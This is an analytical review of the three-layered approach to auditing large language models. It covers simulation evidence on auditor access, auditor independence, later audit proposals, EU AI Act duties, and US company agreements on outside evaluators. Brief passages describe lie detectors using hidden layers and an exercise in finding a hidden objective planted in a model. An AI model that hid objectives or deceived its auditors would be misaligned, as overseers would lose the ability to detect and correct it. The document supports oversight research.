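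In one simulation, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the auditor was comparing the groups' average outputs, and could already see the outputs. The result supports the decision to give application auditors low access when they look for unequal treatment, as long as they can make enough queries.

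The results were very different in the other simulation, where a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to one input as its answer to another, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. With access to the answers alone, the auditor scored 0.50 on the same scale as the lie detectors, which is no better than guessing, however much data or computing capacity it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers added about 0.11 more in total.

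These classifiers had only five input features, and the researchers chose substitutions that would be hard to detect. Other methods might catch more, so the result does not prove that auditors of real products would miss such substitutions. A model auditor under the three-layered approach could also run the model directly instead of relying on the developer to report its answers, but an application auditor usually could not. In the invented hiring case, for example, the impact auditor would have had to take the applicants' records largely on trust.

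Mökander and colleagues want external auditors partly because companies have reasons to hide bad news, but audits with low access work best if the company is honest. They respond that the audits should be collaborative, and they admit that success depends on responsible people at each level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it. It would be safer to let application auditors ask for deeper access when they have grounds to suspect tampering.

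For model audits, the evidence mostly supports the access that the three-layered approach calls for. In the lie-detection experiment, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the detectors' score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A detector with this one layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model text and read its replies did not. But access did not solve the problem of unfamiliar lies, and on one kind the detectors did slightly worse with more access.

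Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of the internal documents and staff interviews that governance audits rely on. They do describe how little of this access outsiders had after the Hugging Face break-in. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The governance audit in the 2023 paper would give an auditor far more access than that, before anything had gone wrong.

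## Who does the auditing, and what has been adopted since 2023

Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors for all three layers, but they do not say who these auditors should be. They put the question outside their paper's scope, partly because countries and industries were already setting up their own institutions to check AI systems. They do list five arrangements from other fields:

| Auditor | Who pays | Example from another field |
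|---|---|---|
| Private firm | The audited company, which also chooses the firm | Accounting firms that audit company accounts |
| Government agency | Government, industry or both | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines |
| Industry body | Member companies, through fees | The British Safety Council, which audits workplace health and safety |
| Non-profit | Public grants and donations | The Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry |
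| International organisation | Member countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which audits nuclear medicine |

Different auditors can cover different layers. A governance auditor has to understand how companies are run, a model auditor needs technical skill, and an application auditor usually needs to know the field in which people use the product. For example, the FDA's existing checks on medical devices could include the application audit of a device that uses a language model.

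The paper discusses the trade-offs of only the first two arrangements. Private firms are under pressure to innovate, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but they depend on good relations with clients and may collude with them. A government agency could be more uniform and independent, but it might slow releases and stifle innovation, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

They don't evaluate the other three, which is odd, because they end by recommending that like-minded providers set up and fund an industry body. The companies it audits would still be funding it. One company would probably find it harder to dismiss an industry body than a private firm, but a few large members could still pressure it together.

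### Whether the choice of auditor can wait

Mökander and colleagues justify leaving open who should do the auditing by saying that any external auditor could use their blueprint. Its feasibility and effectiveness, they argue, therefore "do not hinge on the question of institutional design". Yet they write in their conclusion that "No auditing procedure is stronger than the institutions backing it", and that the lack of suitable institutions limits what the blueprint can achieve.

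A private firm and a government agency could follow the same audit procedure, but a firm that fears losing its client may write a softer report. *Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach* makes independence a condition of success, and independence depends largely on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in areas such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms. They called for sustained attention to the design of the institutions around audits. The 2023 paper cites their work.

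New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software. But according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the law gives auditors a reason to meet only its minimum rules on independence, whether or not those rules protect the quality of the audit. The result may be "audit-washing", where an audit distracts people from the harms it was supposed to prevent.

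Researchers have often left the auditor's role vague. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents and found that more than half did not specify a role for the auditor.

### Whether an auditor can be independent and collaborative

An auditor can work with a company and remain independent, provided that the company supplies information and does not control the audit. Asking engineers to explain a test, or letting the company correct factual errors in a draft, need not compromise anyone's judgement. Security testing already works this way. Companies hire people to break into their systems, and both sides then work on fixing the weaknesses. The auditor's independence is at risk when the company decides what the auditor may examine or what the public gets to read.

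The three-layered approach proposed by Mökander and colleagues goes too far in having auditors help shape the design of future models as well as check the company's claims. An auditor who recommends a safeguard this year may have to judge it next year, and will have some reason to find that it works.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose keeping auditing strictly separate from consulting. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before taking certain roles. Auditors' pay could not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this last rule isn't enough, since an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

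It is harder for AI auditors to be independent because there are few leading AI companies. In other fields, an auditor's independence may be considered under threat if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited six AI companies, charged them all the same and did no other work would get about 17% of its income from each, and would need a seventh client to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, which is realistic but would weaken the protection somewhat.

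### What later proposals add

*Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about companies that develop systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor could assess a company's best-known product correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. For instance, the public chatbot might be well controlled while staff use a more dangerous model with fewer safeguards.

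They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- *Level 1* takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests one system, mostly through its ordinary interface, and relies heavily on what the company says. They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- *Level 2* takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditor interviews staff, reads internal documents and repeats some of the company's own tests.
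- *Level 3* is a multiyear engagement with full access to the company's models and the authority to investigate any area of concern.
- *Level 4* is continuous and should catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources.

Neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026. They could cost several million dollars a year, though Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose and very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading-edge AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

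*Frontier AI Auditing* largely leaves out firms that only build on other companies' models. It notes that corrections to a model reach many products, and argues that nobody can fully trust a product audit unless the underlying model has been audited too. That is a good reason to start with the developers, but it would not help the applicants in the hypothetical hiring case, whose problem came to light only when someone audited the product. Brundage and colleagues accept that such products need their own checks but do not design them.

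Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that already assess AI models for developers, helped write the proposal. They know the work well, but some of their employers could also gain from more demand for such assessments.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe an internal unit that reports directly to the board. It would audit at the model, system and governance levels. These have similar names to the layers of the 2023 paper, but the system level covers the developer's own access controls, monitoring and incident response, not other firms' products.

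They rate model audits high for cost, disruption to releases and how quickly the findings go out of date. They rate system audits medium on all three and governance audits low. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, while a company rarely changes who has the authority to stop a release.

If these ratings are roughly right, a model audit before release is not enough. When continuous monitoring is left to application audits, a provider might not learn that its test results are out of date until a product causes problems. It would be safer to repeat at least some of the model tests after release.

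Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but they can miss a lot. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software.

Gomez and colleagues favour staffing the internal unit with a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. This would give the company outside expertise while keeping its most sensitive material inside. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audits independent enough on their own. The two proposals are compatible, because Gomez and colleagues want internal audits to complement external ones, but an internal unit would not satisfy the 2023 paper's requirement for outside auditors.

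Someone has to write the rules for auditors, whether they work in an internal unit or an outside firm. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to keep those rules up to date. They point out that OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and added image input and output in less than a year. A standard written for the original version would have missed much of what later versions could do. The board would also promote audits of how companies develop their models and of their attitude to safety.

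Manheim and colleagues believe that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility, which counts against the industry body in the 2023 paper. A board with public backing would be more credible, but it would not guarantee good audits. The United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Brundage and colleagues cite a report in which the board found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, though its inspections did expose the problem.

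The remaining disagreement is about how much governments should do. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that governments should make audits compulsory and that professional auditors should carry them out. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors under public oversight, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Company accounts are audited in a similar way, and this seems the most practical option for AI too, as long as the public body can punish bad auditors.

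### What European law requires

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act for having nothing like governance or model audits, although it had checks that resembled application audits. This slightly overstated the gap, since they also mention that the draft required a risk management system for high-risk AI. The final Act, adopted in 2024, closes part of the gap.

The EU AI Act now requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and tell downstream developers what the models can and cannot do. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to have. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

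A model auditor would do much of this, but the Act lets the provider do it alone. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which is close to the government-agency arrangement in the 2023 paper.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Verma and colleagues explain that it fills the gap until formal European standards are ready. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test any of their models that pose systemic risk and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

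A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The public may learn much less than the regulator, because the company sends any available outside reports to the Commission's AI Office but has to publish only a summary of its own risk report, and only if necessary to deal with systemic risks.

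The Code is weaker on governance. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires a company to make someone responsible for checking how it manages systemic risk and to have the results reported to its board, but it places no direct duty on an outside auditor. An internal unit could do this checking. Independence is also limited for products, because the Act lets developers assess their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring. European rules now cover parts of all three layers, but they come closest to requiring outside auditors at the model layer.

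The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but does not have to follow the Code's rule on outside evaluators.

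### What American companies have agreed to

American companies have moved quickly towards outside auditing in the past few months, but mostly by voluntary agreement. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also form internal safety teams. The deadline implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September.

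The accord focuses on internal controls, so it belongs mainly to the governance layer. Minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may have no common standard to check the companies against. It is also not yet clear who will control the publication of the auditors' findings. The accord does not bind the many other firms that build products on these companies' models.

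In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit, would get access similar to that of its own employees. This should let them examine both the company's governance and its models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

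This is far more than the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. It is also one of the methods Brundage and colleagues suggested for continuous monitoring at their higher levels of assurance. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but METR's position is weaker, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

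OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The layers each organisation covers depend on the scope set in its agreement. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter if a report concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

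Both companies have given outsiders a way to find problems that tests through a public interface would miss. However, each company chose its own assessors, and METR works with both, which shows how few organisations can do this job. Neither arrangement replaces application audits, because the assessors work inside the developers, not in the hospitals, banks or recruitment firms that use their models.

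### Whether policymakers used the paper

The new rules and agreements resemble parts of the three-layered approach, but this does not show that anyone based them on it. In later proposals, Brundage and colleagues list the paper among the frameworks they build on, and Manheim and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing interest in AI audits. Gomez and colleagues use similar levels but do not cite it.

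A link to government policy is harder to establish. European laws do not normally cite academic papers, so the AI Act gives no evidence either way. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended compulsory independent evaluations of high-risk AI in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), but many people had already called for them. It is unconfirmed whether the report cites the 2023 paper, and a citation would not prove that the paper changed the agency's position.
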